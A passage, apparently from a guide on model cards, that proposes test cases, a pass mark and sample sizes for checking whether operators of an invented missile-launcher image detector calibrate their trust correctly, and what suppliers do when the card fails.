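The cases have to include some in which the system deserves trust. For the invented detector, they might be these:

| Case | Right response | What a wrong response would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Launcher label over snow, scored 96% | Confirm with a second sensor | The score outweighed the warning |
| Snowy picture with no boxes | Search it | Readers took silence to mean that nothing was there |
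| Launcher label over desert, with a missile tube in view | Report it | The card made readers too suspicious |
| No boxes at night | Search it as if the detector were off | Readers took "not tested" to mean "works" |

A reasonable pass mark would be for nine in ten card readers to respond correctly to each dangerous case, and for that share to be clearly higher than in the group without the card. Testing more readers makes the result more reliable. If 27 of 30 get a case right, the true share could be as low as 74%, but if 54 of 60 do, it is unlikely to be much below 80%.

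Testers could not run the full test for every monthly update. They could reserve it for a system's first card and for major changes, and try individual new lines on a few operators. Designers can also learn from smaller trials. In *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), analysts who tried a redesigned card said its layout, visual elements and added guidance helped them understand it.

A failed test means the card is inadequate, so its writers should revise it and test it on new readers. If, after two rewrites, people still trust a 96% score when the system is used over snow, the supplier should stop displaying the score in that setting.
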